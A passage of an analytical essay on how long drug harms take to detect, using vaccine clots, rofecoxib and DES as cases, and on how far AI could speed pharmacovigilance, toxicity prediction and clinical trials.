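That last advantage disappeared when investigators counted clots of every kind. On 18 March, the European Medicines Agency's *COVID-19 Vaccine AstraZeneca* (2021) put the number of reported cases at 469, fewer than expected in the general population. This was less reassuring than it may seem, because doctors leave many cases unreported. At the end of the month, the agency's *AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine* still described a causal link as possible but unproven. On 8 April the agency published an analysis of only the clots in the brain's veins, which were 7.73 times as frequent as expected. A separate analysis in Denmark and Norway put the ratio at 20.25, according to *First dose ChAdOx1 and BNT162b2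 COVID-19 vaccinations and cerebral venous sinus thrombosis*.

Higgins and colleagues show how easily a broader definition can hide the effect. They searched the records of four English hospitals for any patient with a clot and low platelets in the first three months of 2021, and found 170. Most were over 60, and 99 were unvaccinated. Across all ages, the rate in the four weeks after AstraZeneca's vaccine was 1.52 times the usual rate, which could have been chance. The increase was statistically significant only among people aged 18 to 39, who seldom have such clots, and that estimate rested on five cases after vaccination.

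The FDA authorised the Johnson & Johnson vaccine on 27 February 2021, and US agencies recommended pausing its use 45 days later, on 13 April, according to the CDC, the national public health agency. *Joint CDC and FDA Statement on Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 Vaccine* (Schuchat and Marks, 2021) reported six cases of a rare type of blood clot in more than 6.8 million doses. American doctors knew what to look for because they knew about the European cases.

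None of these decisions required knowing what caused the clots. The explanation came in February 2026, when *Adenoviral Inciting Antigen and Somatic Hypermutation in VITT* (2026) traced them to antibodies against an adenovirus protein. In people with certain variants of an antibody gene, a specific mutation can redirect those antibodies to a protein that platelets release.

### Rofecoxib and heart attacks

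Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib (Vioxx) for more than five years, although its harm appeared within months and tens of millions of people took it. The FDA approved it in May 1999. By 2000 Merck had the results of VIGOR, a trial that compared it with an older painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis. Over a median of nine months, 0.4% of patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, compared with 0.1% of those on naproxen.

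VIGOR had no placebo group, so its result could mean either that rofecoxib caused heart attacks or that naproxen prevented them, as Merck argued. In April 2002 the FDA approved a new label that described the finding. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial called APPROVe found more heart attacks, strokes and similar events among patients taking rofecoxib. The trial had 2,586 patients, all with a history of bowel polyps, and the rate of these events was 1.50 per 100 patient-years on rofecoxib and 0.78 on placebo.

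Voluntary reports were of little use for detecting rofecoxib's harm, because heart attacks are common among older people with arthritis and no single case looked suspicious. Detecting it required comparing users with similar non-users. At the rates in APPROVe, the formula for common illnesses shows that this comparison needs about 3,500 people per group, followed for a year. Rofecoxib had more users than that very early, so a shortage of exposed patients can't explain the delay.

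Comparing the health records of users and non-users would have been quicker than a new trial, but the results would have been easier to dispute, because a doctor's reason for prescribing a drug may itself predict the illness. Hammad and colleagues give an example from rofecoxib's class, the COX-2 inhibitors. Doctors tend to prescribe them to patients who are prone to stomach bleeding, so the drugs can appear to cause bleeding that would have happened anyway.

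Random assignment avoids this problem, and the randomised evidence already existed. Jüni and colleagues pooled the trials in *The Lancet* in 2004 and found that, by the end of 2000, the data showed a heart attack risk on rofecoxib 2.3 times that in the comparison groups, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Most of the relevant comparison patients had taken naproxen, so Merck's argument was still somewhat plausible in 2000, but a placebo-controlled trial to test it could have started then. Confirming the harm and deciding what to do about it therefore took nearly four years, although the harm itself took only months to appear.

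### Diethylstilbestrol and cancer in daughters

With the pregnancy drug DES, by contrast, most of the delay was latency, and confirmation was quick. In the late 1960s, doctors in Boston noticed several young women with a vaginal cancer that hardly ever occurred at their age. In 1971, Herbst and colleagues compared eight such patients, aged 15 to 22, with 32 other women of the same age. The mothers of seven of the eight patients had taken DES during the pregnancy, and none of the other 32 mothers had. Forty families were enough to establish the link because the cancer was so rare without the drug and exposure was so uncommon among healthy women.

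The eight patients were born between 1946 and 1951, so latency accounted for nearly all of the wait in their cases. A daughter of one of the first users, in 1940, would have turned 15 in about 1955, roughly the earliest anyone could have seen the harm. Part of the delay between 1955 and 1971 was probably avoidable. At a risk of about 1 in 1,000, a register of 3,000 exposed daughters would have had a 95% chance of including at least one case, but nobody had a reason to keep one. To find the cause, a doctor who saw a single patient would have had to ask what her mother took two decades earlier.

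If ten million women had taken DES in January 1940, thousands of their daughters would have developed the cancer. Doctors would surely have noticed before 1971, but still not until the girls reached adolescence.

### How the kind of harm changes the delay

The three histories differ in era, type of product and harm, so drugs for a single condition make a closer comparison. *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) covers 25 weight-loss drugs withdrawn between 1964 and 2009. The median time from launch to the first report of harm was 5.5 years for damage to the heart and circulation, and 15 years for abuse or dependence. Withdrawal was also faster for heart damage, at a median of six months after the first report, compared with seven years for abuse.

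The age of the drugs could explain some of this gap, because many of those that people abused were amphetamines from the 1930s to 1950s, when monitoring was poor. But the gap persists among drugs launched in the 1960s. The first reports of harm came five years after launch for aminorex and two years after launch for cloforex, both of which damaged the heart and lungs. For four stimulants that led to abuse or psychiatric problems, the first reports took 18, 20, 29 and 31 years.

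Dependence on a drug probably takes longer to detect than heart damage because patients with heart damage end up in hospital, while dependence builds slowly and patients may hide it. Doctors may also blame the patient instead of the drug. People can become dependent on a stimulant within months, so biological latency doesn't explain a delay of years.

Serious heart damage can also go unnoticed for years. Benfluorex went on sale in 1976 as an add-on treatment for overweight patients with diabetes. The first cases of heart valve damage attributed to it appeared in 2003, and it left the European market in 2009. Onakpoya and colleagues cite an estimate of at least 1,300 deaths in France alone. Rimonabant, by contrast, raised concerns about depression and suicide within a year of its approval in 2006 and was withdrawn in 2007. Drugs linked to deaths were generally withdrawn quickly, with a median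 of one year from first report to withdrawal.

### Which steps speed up with more users

When more people start a product at once, uptake and signal detection speed up almost in proportion. So does confirmation, to the extent that it depends on counting cases. Recognition also improves, but less predictably. Doctors in Norway saw six cases in two weeks. If the same six had been spread across a continent over a decade, they would probably have looked like bad luck.

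Doctors do not report a larger share of cases just because more people use a product. If the illness is rare and striking, a large number of users can still produce enough reports to reveal the harm. When the illness is common, like the heart attacks linked to rofecoxib, extra reports add little, and investigators need records or trials that show how often similar people fall ill without the drug.

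Regulatory decisions depend more on the strength of the evidence and the severity of the harm than on the number of users. The vaccine decisions took weeks, during a pandemic and under accelerated review. The amphetamine-like drug phenmetrazine stayed on sale everywhere for 23 years after the first report of abuse.

Having more users doesn't shorten the delay between exposure and illness, though in a large group a few people may fall ill unusually early. Once a product has enough users for doctors to detect a harm soon after it appears, adding more provides little extra information and exposes more people. If ten million people take a product in its first month and it harms 1 in 10,000 of them after ten years, about 1,000 people will already be on course for that harm before doctors see the first case.

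## Can AI detect or predict harms sooner?

AI could shorten the delay by helping doctors and regulators recognise a harm sooner once patients have it, or by helping researchers predict the harm before anyone takes the drug. Regulators already use AI for some detection work, but nobody can detect an illness before it develops. Prediction could in principle remove the whole delay, though so far it works best for harms that appear quickly.

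### Comparing reports between drugs

Regulators were searching for signals with statistics long before language models existed. The proportional reporting ratio is one form of disproportionality analysis, the standard way of comparing reports about one drug with reports about all others. Another form, the reporting odds ratio (ROR), starts from a table with four cells. In this made-up example, the reaction is liver failure:

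| | Liver failure | Other reactions |
|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 3 | b = 297 |
| All other drugs | c = 2,000 | d = 998,000 |

The ratio and its 95% confidence interval are

ROR = (a × d) / (b × c)

exp( ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d) )

Here the ratio is 5.0 and the interval runs from 1.6 to 15.7. *Drug spectrum and disproportionality signals for diabetes insipidus in FAERS* requires at least three reports and a lower bound above 1 for a signal, so this drug just qualifies. With 30 reports of liver failure out of 3,000, the ratio would be the same but the interval would narrow to between 3.5 and 7.2. The FDA uses a related method that pulls ratios based on few reports towards 1, which reduces false alarms.

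The ratio can't measure risk, because the database doesn't show how many people took the drug. It also depends on what else people report. If patients sent in another 2,700 reports of headaches, liver failure would make up only 0.1% of the drug's reports, half the share for other drugs. The signal would vanish even though the number of liver failures hadn't changed. Publicity can instead strengthen a signal. In Hashiguchi and colleagues' data, 121 of 123 reports of suicidal behaviour with the anti-smoking drug varenicline reached the FDA in or after the quarter of its first warning.

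Three common measures had a sensitivity of only 34% to 48% in the FDA's database, according to a Japanese regulator's report that Hashiguchi and colleagues cite. Lower thresholds would catch more harms, but people have to investigate each alarm. The European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026) shows how few are confirmed. The agency reviewed 1,201 potential signals in 2025. Its safety committee assessed 60 confirmed signals that year, 33 from the agency and 27 from member states, and recommended label changes for 26. Drug companies also searched the European database under a pilot scheme from 2018 to 2025 and submitted 61 signals, of which regulators confirmed one.

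More alarms would therefore add work without necessarily leading to earlier warnings. AI can save more time by getting good reports into the system sooner and by sorting the alarms.

### What prompt reporting could save

Hashiguchi and colleagues estimated, for all six of their drugs, how much earlier signals would have appeared if every report had reached the FDA within 15 days of the patient's reaction. Only the first three reactions in the table were on the label at launch. The ranges span the results from the three statistical measures.

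| Drug and reaction | Actual signal, months after launch | With 15-day reporting | Months saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosuvastatin, muscle breakdown | 5–10 | 0–1 | 4–10 |
| Aripiprazole, malignant syndrome | 2–7 | 2–4 | 0–5 |
| Teriparatide, high blood calcium | 5–9 | 2–7 | 0–5 |
| Telithromycin, liver injury | 18–23 | 9–11 | 7–14 |
| Varenicline, suicidal behaviour | 19–24 | 7–12 | 7–14 |
| Exenatide, pancreatitis | 33–44 | 0–5 | 31–41 |

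For the three new reactions, the calculation probably overstates how much time prompt reporting alone would save, because it also assumes that doctors would have recognized the reactions sooner. Of the 328 reports of pancreatitis with exenatide, 284 arrived in or after the quarter when the FDA first warned about it. Many of the doctors who filed them presumably suspected exenatide only because of the warning. The calculation moves their reports back to 15 days after the patient fell ill, when the doctors had no particular reason to file one.

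US rules require drug manufacturers to report serious, unexpected reactions within 15 days of learning about them. Most of the delay seems to come earlier, between the patient falling ill and someone deciding to report it. Software that scans every patient's record could shorten that stage, because it doesn't depend on a doctor suspecting the drug first.

### Language models that read records and reports

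Language models are good at finding side effects in medical text. *Large Language Models in Adverse Drug Reaction Detection and Pharmacovigilance* (Kim, Oh and Jeong, 2026) reviewed 83 studies, 26 of them on hospital notes. One system for detecting pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lungs, as a complication of hospital care found 87.5% to 100% of cases and correctly ruled out the condition in 94.9% to 98.9% of other patients.

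A model with such percentages can still raise mostly false alarms when the side effect is rare. *Large Language Models for Drug-Related Adverse Events in Oncology Pharmacy* describes a test on cancer patients' records in which a model had a sensitivity of about 95% and a specificity of about 94%, yet only about 15% of its flags were correct. Suppose 110 of 10,000 hospital visits involve the side effect. The model finds about 105 of them but also flags 6% of the other 9,890 visits, or 593, so only 105 of its 698 flags are correct. The model is still useful, because a person has to read 698 records instead of 10,000. In another comparison in the review, a language model cut the time needed to go through about 9,000 patients' charts from nine weeks to ten minutes.

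Models are weaker at judging whether the drug caused the illness. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 with three experts on 337 such judgements, using reports from the FDA's database. The models agreed with the experts 58% to 80% of the time, depending on the model and the prompt. On a measure that penalises both missed cases and wrong flags, the most accurate setup scored 0.90 out of 1 for cases the experts called "unlikely" but only 0.29 for "possible" ones. The first reports of a new harm will often be "possible" cases, because nobody has yet ruled out other causes.

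*Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance* (Lopez, Boccia and Sessa, 2026) describes a system that uses four AI agents to help judge whether a drug caused a reported event. One agent searched the literature, one checked the drug's label, one looked for objective evidence and one weighed the clinical details. A human assessor then scored each case from the agents' notes, and the final verdict matched the experts' reference answer for 79.4% of 1,562 drug–event pairs. The same assessor had drafted the reference answers, which may have raised the agreement.

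Stronger models have come out since these tests, but part of the problem is that many reports omit the patient's other illnesses or what happened when the patient stopped the drug. A better model can't recover facts that nobody wrote down, though it could prompt the doctor for them while the patient is still in hospital.

Regulators mostly use AI to support their staff. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, a language model whose uses include summarising adverse events. FDA's *Natural Language Processing Oct 2025 Webinar* (2025) presented a method to aid expert review by detecting duplicate reports, with 96% sensitivity and 96% specificity. In March 2026 the agency began replacing seven databases, which together took in about six million reports a year, with one system that publishes reports in real time instead of quarterly. Outside researchers can now see reports up to three months sooner,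 but the FDA's own analysts probably save much less time. According to Cooke's *Introduction*, the EMA is exploring more than 100 uses of AI, including better signal detection.

### Linked insurance and hospital records

Health records can reveal an increase in a common illness, such as the heart attacks caused by the painkiller rofecoxib, even if no doctor reports a case. The FDA's Sentinel system sends the same query to many organisations, which run it on their own insurance claims and hospital records and return only the totals. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Pharmacovigilance for Neuropsychiatric Therapies* explains that, unlike voluntary reports, these records show how many people took a drug and cover patients for longer. The FDA has similar programmes for biologics and devices.

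Analysts usually use Sentinel to check for a harm that somebody already suspects. Other methods, such as TreeScan, can search for harms without a prior suspicion. TreeScan arranges diagnoses in a tree from broad to specific, tests every branch, and corrects for the number of tests. That could help detect harms like the vaccine-related clots, which stood out only under a narrow definition. *Mapping the applications and methodological characteristics of the TreeScan method in pharmacovigilance*, which covers 44 studies, found that researchers have used TreeScan mainly for vaccines.

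Another method compares how often the same patient falls ill on and off a drug, so lasting differences between patients don't distort the result. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* applied it to British records from 1997 and 1998 and found 14 signals, five of them for reactions not yet on the drugs' labels. But the method missed tendinitis from the antibiotic ciprofloxacin, a reaction already on its label, and detected it only in records from 2017 and 2018.

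Success on past cases can be misleading because researchers know the answer in advance. In *Signal detection of adverse events in medical devices using natural language processing*, a text analysis detected a pain signal for pelvic mesh in 2014, three years before Australia withdrew the device. The result was stable only when the researchers compared pelvic mesh with hernia mesh. An analyst in 2014 would have had to choose that comparison, and a suitable threshold, without knowing that the device would be withdrawn. Doctors also report and record a well-known reaction differently from a new one, so a method that detects known harms may not work as well in routine detection.

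A fair test uses only data from before regulators recognised the harm. *Development of a European Union Time-Indexed Reference Dataset* (Kefala, Painter and colleagues, 2026) made such tests easier by recording when each reaction was added to the labels of drugs authorised across the EU. Of 110,823 drug–reaction pairs, 25.5% were added after approval. Language models are harder to test, because a model trained on accounts of rofecoxib's withdrawal may appear to detect the drug's danger in data from 2000. The best test therefore uses harms that came to light after the model's training ended.

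Even perfect surveillance could not detect slow-developing illnesses until they appeared. *Pharmacoepidemiology in chronic diseases* describes an analysis in which patients who developed cancer while on older arthritis drugs had started them a median of 3.6 to 7.1 years earlier, depending on the drug. For a newer class of pills, the medians ranged from 0.8 to 1.7 years, but these pills have been on sale for less time, so late cancers have had less chance to appear.

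### Predicting harm before anyone takes the drug

The tests that drug developers use now leave plenty of room for improvement. Van Meer and colleagues found that animal studies had identified only 19% of 93 serious harms that emerged after drugs went on sale.

Computational toxicology tries to predict harm from a molecule's structure. A model trains on compounds of known toxicity and learns which chemical features tend to accompany harm. Two widely used public datasets, Tox21 and ToxCast, cover about 15,000 molecules but mainly record how cells react in a dish, sometimes at concentrations that would never occur in a patient. ClinTox, which records whether drugs proved toxic in clinical trials, has only 1,478 molecules. Each has a single yes-or-no label, so a model can't learn from ClinTox whether a drug damaged the liver or the nerves.

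The best results concern the liver and the heart. An organ-on-a-chip is a small device in which human cells grow with fluid flowing past them, as in the body. In 2022, researchers at Emulate, which makes these chips, reported testing a liver chip on 27 drugs. It identified 87% of the toxic drugs and wrongly flagged none of the safe ones. However, fewer than 27 of the drugs were safe, so by the rule of three the true false-alarm rate could still exceed 11%. In June 2026, *AI Roundup* reported that the FDA was reviewing an AI tool designed to predict liver injury from drugs (Shroff, 2026).

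Drug developers routinely test whether a molecule blocks hERG, a channel that helps heart cells reset between beats. Blocking it can cause a fatal heart rhythm, which is why the allergy drug terfenadine left the market in the 1990s. The test also gives false positives. Verapamil, a common heart drug, blocks hERG but rarely causes this rhythm because it also blocks a calcium channel.

These tests detect damage that appears in cells within minutes to weeks. They are of little use for predicting cancer after ten years, dependence, or harm to a patient's children. They can also miss harms that appear quickly but only under an unusual combination of circumstances. In 1993, 15 Japanese patients died within weeks of the launch of the antiviral sorivudine. Their gut bacteria had turned sorivudine into a compound that stopped the body from breaking down a cancer drug they were also taking. Liver cells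 on a chip would probably have looked healthy if given sorivudine alone.

Human genetics is the most promising source of evidence on slow harms. Some people are born with a gene variant that weakens the protein a drug blocks, so their medical records show what decades of mild blocking do. Statins, for example, lower cholesterol by blocking an enzyme. People with variants that weaken this enzyme have lower cholesterol but a slightly higher risk of type 2 diabetes. Statins raise that risk too, but the FDA added a warning about blood sugar only in 2012, 25 years after it approved the first statin. With today's genetic databases, researchers could have looked for the link before anyone took a statin.

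Minikel and Nelson found that a side effect was about twice as likely when genetic evidence linked the drug's target to a similar condition. That helps researchers decide what to monitor, but it is too weak to base approval decisions on. Genetic evidence also covers only harms that come from a drug acting on its intended target or another known protein, not those that occur when the drug breaks down into something poisonous.

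Virtual cells, models that predict how a cell responds to a drug or a genetic change, are at an earlier stage. In 2025 Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders found that several deep learning models predicted the effects of genetic changes no better than simple linear formulas. Newer models may well do better, but their training data usually come from cells measured hours or days after the change. To predict a harm in the tenth year, a virtual patient would also need to represent ageing, immunity and the interaction of many organs, and somebody would have to check its long-term predictions against real people.

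### Training on harms that take decades

A model that learns to predict twenty-year harms from examples needs data on patients who were treated at least twenty years ago. For new kinds of treatment, that data doesn't exist. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy, which uses engineered immune cells against cancer, in 2017, so no one will have twenty years of data on an approved CAR-T therapy before 2037. By then, developers will probably have moved on to newer designs.

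Wrong labels make the problem worse. In 1965, a dataset of drugs given in pregnancy would have listed DES as ineffective but safe for the child. A model trained on it would have predicted that synthetic oestrogens do not harm a foetus. More computing power wouldn't have corrected the error, because nobody had yet connected the daughters' cancers to the drug.

Decades of records exist on hundreds of drugs from before 2006, and AI could extract far more from them than anyone has so far, including harms that doctors missed. This would help most with new drugs that resemble old ones. Kefala and colleagues found that only 21.7% of the reaction terms on European drug labels appeared for just one product, so most kinds of reaction have occurred with more than one drug. But two drugs can cause the same reaction through different mechanisms, and a model trained on examples of only one mechanism may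 miss the other.

A stronger reply is that understanding how one drug causes harm can help predict harm from others. Once researchers understood how terfenadine disturbed the heart, they could test molecules with quite different structures for the same effect, without waiting for more deaths. The 2026 explanation of the clots after adenovirus vaccines may let developers check new vaccines in a similar way. But in both cases, patients had to be harmed before anyone knew which mechanism to look for, so this reply works poorly for the first drug with a given mechanism.

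A better understanding of biology might help even with the first. Software can already model whether a molecule is likely to bind to proteins other than its target, without needing examples of patients who were harmed. If genetic data then show what happens to people born with a weak version of one of those proteins, researchers could predict a harm that no drug has yet caused. This seems the most plausible way out of the circularity. It depends on knowing what each protein does over a lifetime and on someone having a suitable genetic variant. Developers would also have to trust the prediction enough to abandon a drug that looks good in trials.

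### How much of the delay could each route remove?

The rough estimate below assumes a length for each stage. The fast harm appears within months of the first dose, and its stages total 4.2 years, the median time from approval to a drug's first safety event. The slow harm takes ten years to develop. The division into stages and the time saved are guesses.

| Stage | Fast harm, years | Slow harm, years | Time saved by AI detection |
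|---|---|---|---|
| Patients start taking the drug | 1.0 | 1.0 | None |
| The harm develops | 0.5 | 10.0 | None |
| Recognition and reporting | 1.2 | 2.3 | Three quarters |
| Signal and confirmation | 0.8 | 1.0 | Half |
| Official decision | 0.7 | 0.7 | None |
| Total | 4.2 | 15.0 | |

On these assumptions, faster detection shortens the delay for the fast harm by 1.3 years, or 31%, and the delay for the slow harm by 2.2 years, or 15%. Most of the time saved for the fast harm, about 11 months, comes from recognition and reporting. That is within the 7 to 14 months that Hashiguchi and colleagues estimated for telithromycin and varenicline. If AI cuts recognition time by only a third and confirmation time by only a quarter, the delays shrink by 14% for the fast harm and 7% for the slow one. If it eliminates the recognition stage and cuts confirmation time by three quarters and decision time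 by half, they shrink by 51% and 23%.

Prediction either eliminates the delay for a given harm or leaves it unchanged, so it reduces the average delay by the share of harms it catches. The relevant harms are those that today's tests miss, which makes them harder to predict than those of a typical toxic compound. Suppose better models catch 20% of fast harms and 5% of slow ones, with enough confidence for developers to act. The average delay would then fall by the same percentages. Combined with faster detection, prediction would cut the average delay by about 45% for fast harms and 19% for slow ones.

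Better prediction would reduce the delay for slow harms far more than further improvements in detection. Even if a system recognised, confirmed and acted on the slow harm the day it first appeared, 11 of the 15 years of delay would remain. Reliably predicting half of all slow harms would halve their average delay without any improvement in detection.

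## How far can AI shorten clinical trials?

Regulators would need very reliable predictions about a drug before letting it skip testing in people, and that testing takes years. Drugs that finished clinical development in 2025 had spent a median of 10 years in it, according to *Accelerating Drug Development from First in Human to Approval* (2026) by IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug developers. The median was 9.7 years in 2023 and 8.9 in 2024, the trade journal Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports. These totals can't yet show much effect of AI, because a drug that finished in 2025 typically entered trials around 2015.

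*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives a similar total of 10.5 years for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020, with 2.3 years in phase 1, 3.6 in phase 2, 3.3 in phase 3 and 1.3 with regulators. These phases are longer than most of the trial lengths in the FDA's guide, presumably because they include the gaps between trials. Those gaps grew by three months in the latest figures from IQVIA's research institute. Companies use them to raise money, plan the next trial and negotiate with regulators, so there is usually no biological reason for the wait.

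### Where the time goes

During start-up, a trial's sponsor chooses hospitals, signs contracts and obtains ethics approval. This takes five to six months on average, according to *Assessing Study Start-up Practices, Performance, and Perceptions* (2018), a survey of more than 400 companies. It goes faster at hospitals the sponsor has worked with before. Friends of Cancer Research's *Fast to Start, Slow to Scale* looked at pivotal cancer trials (those meant to support approval) from 2020 to 2025. The first American hospitals opened the trial a median of 124 days after the sponsor finalised the trial plan, compared with 308 days for hospitals elsewhere. AI can draft the documents and suggest hospitals, but the sponsor and each hospital still have to agree on a contract.

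Recruitment takes longer and has been getting slower. *Changes in key recruitment performance metrics from 2008–2019* (Brøgger-Mikkelsen, Zibert and colleagues, 2022) analysed phase 3 trials that companies had registered on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US public registry. Median recruitment time rose from 13 months for trials completed in 2008–2011 to 18 months for those completed in 2016–2019, even though sponsors were using more hospitals. The median hospital enrolled six patients. Only 606 trials had usable data on recruitment time, but IQVIA's *Therapeutic Areas Driving Clinical Trial Growth* (2026) gives a similar figure of more than 16 months for 2025.

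The best evidence that AI saves time in trials concerns recruitment. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers randomly divided about 4,500 potential participants in a heart failure trial into two groups. A language model searched the records of one group for eligible patients, and staff searched the other group's records by hand. Thirty-five patients joined from the AI group and 19 from the other. If every hospital saw the same improvement, recruitment would take a little over half as long. The gain would be smaller for a rare disease, because a trial may run out of eligible patients.

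AI has not shortened follow-up, which continues after the last patient joins. The median phase 3 trial in the registry study lasted 28 months, so subtracting 18 months of recruitment leaves about ten. This is a rough estimate because the two medians cover different sets of trials. Trial length also depends heavily on the disease. *Pipeline progress and portfolio management of the top 30 pharma companies* found that studies lasted an average of 3.9 years for drugs that treat cancer or act on the immune system, but 1.1 years for eye and ear drugs.

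The sponsor then analyses the data and writes a clinical study report. On the podcast Cheeky Pint, Anthropic said its model Claude had drafted such reports for the drug company Novo Nordisk. The work normally takes about nine weeks. Claude took five minutes, and a person then spent a few days checking the result. This is a vendor's claim, but it's plausible because language models are good at drafting text from finished tables. However, sponsors also have more to analyse, because the median number of outcomes that a trial measures rose from three to seven between 2004 and 2025, according to Applied Clinical Trials.

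Finally, regulators review the application. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* found that the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before late 1992 to 9.9 months in the decade to 2022. Much of this drop is due to a 1992 law under which companies pay fees for reviews and the agency commits to deadlines.

| Stage of a phase 3 trial | Typical length | Evidence that AI saves time |
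|---|---|---|
| Start-up | 5–6 months | Little so far |
| Recruitment | 16–18 months | Nearly twice as many patients enrolled in one randomised test |
| Follow-up after the last patient joins | About 10 months | None |
| Writing the report | About 2 months | Nearly all of it, by a vendor's account |
| FDA review | About 10 months | Little so far |

These stages add up to nearly four years. If AI halved start-up and recruitment and eliminated report writing, it would save about 14 months.

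Many trials take longer than the medians suggest. Sullenger, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *Characteristics of interventional clinical trials registered in ClinicalTrials.gov, 2018–2023* that, of nearly 8,000 trials of all kinds that began in 2018 with at least one American site, only 60.5% had finished within five years. The pandemic must have delayed some of these trials.

### Why better drugs need smaller trials

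Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because they have to evaluate drugs that barely work. The mathematics supports him on the size of trials. Suppose that a drug changes some measurement by an average of Δ, and that patients vary with a standard deviation of σ. For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

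n ≈ 15.7 × (σ / Δ)²

The number of people a trial needs is inversely proportional to the square of the treatment's effect, so doubling the effect cuts the number to a quarter. This is because random variation in a group's average shrinks only with the square root of the number of people in the group. To detect an effect half as large, researchers have to halve the random variation, which takes four times as many people.

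For example, suppose that blood pressure varies between patients with a standard deviation of 15 points. A trial of a drug that lowers it by 3 points needs about 785 participants, split into two equal groups. If the drug lowers it by 6 points, the trial needs only 196. At 20 new participants a month, the median rate in the registry study for 2016–2019, recruitment would take 39 months for the weaker drug and 10 months for the stronger one.

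But trials also have to look for harms, and these are no easier to find when a drug works better. Only 98 people would take the stronger drug in its trial. If none of them had a particular harm, its risk could still be as high as about 3% by the rule of three, compared with about 0.8% in the larger trial. Regulators may therefore want more participants than are needed to show a benefit.

Follow-up doesn't shrink in the same way when the outcome is rare. Suppose that 2% of untreated women with brittle bones have a fracture each year, and that a drug prevents a fifth of these fractures. A three-year trial would need about 11,800 participants, according to the formula for rare events in the section on detecting harms, adapted for a drug that lowers the risk. If the drug prevented two fifths of fractures, a three-year trial would need only 2,600 participants, but a one-year trial would still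 need about 7,900. This is because the result depends on fractures in the untreated group, and a better drug doesn't make those happen sooner.

Enrolling more people shortens the trial only if the drug starts preventing fractures at once. A treatment that slows ageing may make no visible difference to anyone's health for years, however many people the trial enrolls.

### The dispute over one-year trials

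In early 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed Amodei in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who co-founded a project to make clinical trials faster and more numerous, responded to a short passage about trials with *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. She quotes Amodei as predicting that trials "will take one year".

Teslo misquotes the interview. In the published transcript, Patel remarked that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work, and Amodei replied that trials would go "much faster than we're used to, but not infinitely fast". Patel, not Amodei, then said, "suppose it takes a year". But Teslo is still arguing against a view that Amodei has published, because his earlier essay mentions a delay of "~1 year end-to-end for a drug" and calls such delays compatible with radical change in five to ten years.

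Teslo's main objection is that trials can succeed more often without getting faster. About 10% of drugs that enter trials are eventually approved. AI may raise that share, but sponsors would still have to recruit patients, ship samples, satisfy regulators and wait for outcomes.

Teslo's best example is osteoporosis, which makes bones brittle and mostly affects women after menopause. Researchers have an unusually good animal model for it, because rats without ovaries lose bone much as these women do and their response to a drug predicts the human response well. As a result, 83.7% of phase 3 osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with an average of about 57.8% for all diseases. Yet these trials typically enroll 10,000 to 16,000 people and follow them for three to five years, because fractures are infrequent and depend on many things besides bone strength, such as how often people fall. A trial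 costs $500 million to $1 billion. Teslo counts only two drug candidates left in late-stage development, although many patients need treatment.

The case shows convincingly that a high success rate doesn't make trials short. It is weaker evidence against Amodei's argument, which is about how well drugs work. An osteoporosis drug can be very likely to pass phase 3 and still prevent only a modest share of fractures. A reader at Asimov Press, which published Teslo's essay, similarly argued that if every patient with a chronic disease were perfectly healthy a few months after taking a new drug, nobody would need 15 years of trials to see that it worked. Teslo accepts that researchers can stop a trial early when the benefit is overwhelming, but doesn't think this solves the general problem.

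*An appraisal of drug development timelines in the Era of precision oncology* compared cancer drugs aimed at patients with a particular biological marker, who are more likely to respond, with other cancer drugs. The targeted drugs spent a median of 58.8 months in clinical development, which is nearly five years but more than a third less than the 93.5 months for the others. Review took about six months for both groups. The two groups treated different cancers, so the better match between drug and patient may not explain the whole gap. The lung cancer drug adagrasib took only 2.9 years, according to *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, compared with 7.2 years for the typical rare-disease drug in that study.

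The history of CAR-T cancer therapy supports both sides. Teslo's *Clinic-in-the-Loop* describes how the FDA approved the first version, Kymriah, based on a phase 2 trial in children and young adults with a relapsed leukaemia. Before Kymriah, only 10% to 20% of these patients survived for five years. In the trial, 82% went into complete remission, so the FDA did not need a large phase 3 trial to approve it.

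But researchers had spent more than a decade on small human trials to get there. The first CAR-T cells killed tumours in the laboratory but did not last in patients. Researchers tracked the cells in patients' blood and worked out that the design lacked a second activation signal. They added one, and in a study published in 2011 the new cells multiplied more than a thousandfold and lasted for months. Each round of redesign had to finish before the next could begin. A better understanding of immunology might have made some rounds unnecessary, since biologists already knew that ordinary immune cells need the second signal, but the strength of the result surprised even the therapy's designers.

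Teslo also argues that slow trials affect which drugs companies develop. She cites a 2015 study that found blood cancers attracted 112% more private research investment than solid tumours. The FDA accepted quick surrogate endpoints in about 92% of blood cancer approvals, but in only about half of those for solid tumours. The researchers estimated that bringing a treatment to market one year sooner would raise investment by 7% to 23%. If AI makes drug design cheap for all diseases while trials stay slow, most new drugs may be for diseases where outcomes can be measured quickly.

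### Measuring something sooner

Surrogate endpoints can save years of follow-up. On 19 December 2025 the FDA (2025) qualified bone density at the hip as a surrogate for fractures in osteoporosis trials. According to *Why Validating an Endpoint Took Twelve Years*, a case study from the US think tank IFP, trials that measure bone density might need only 500 to 1,000 patients and less than 18 months. That duration now looks slightly optimistic, because the FDA qualified the change in density over 24 months, according to the medical reference service epocrates. Fracture trials take two to five years, so the surrogate saves at most about three years of follow-up. It also saves the time needed to recruit some 10,000 more people.

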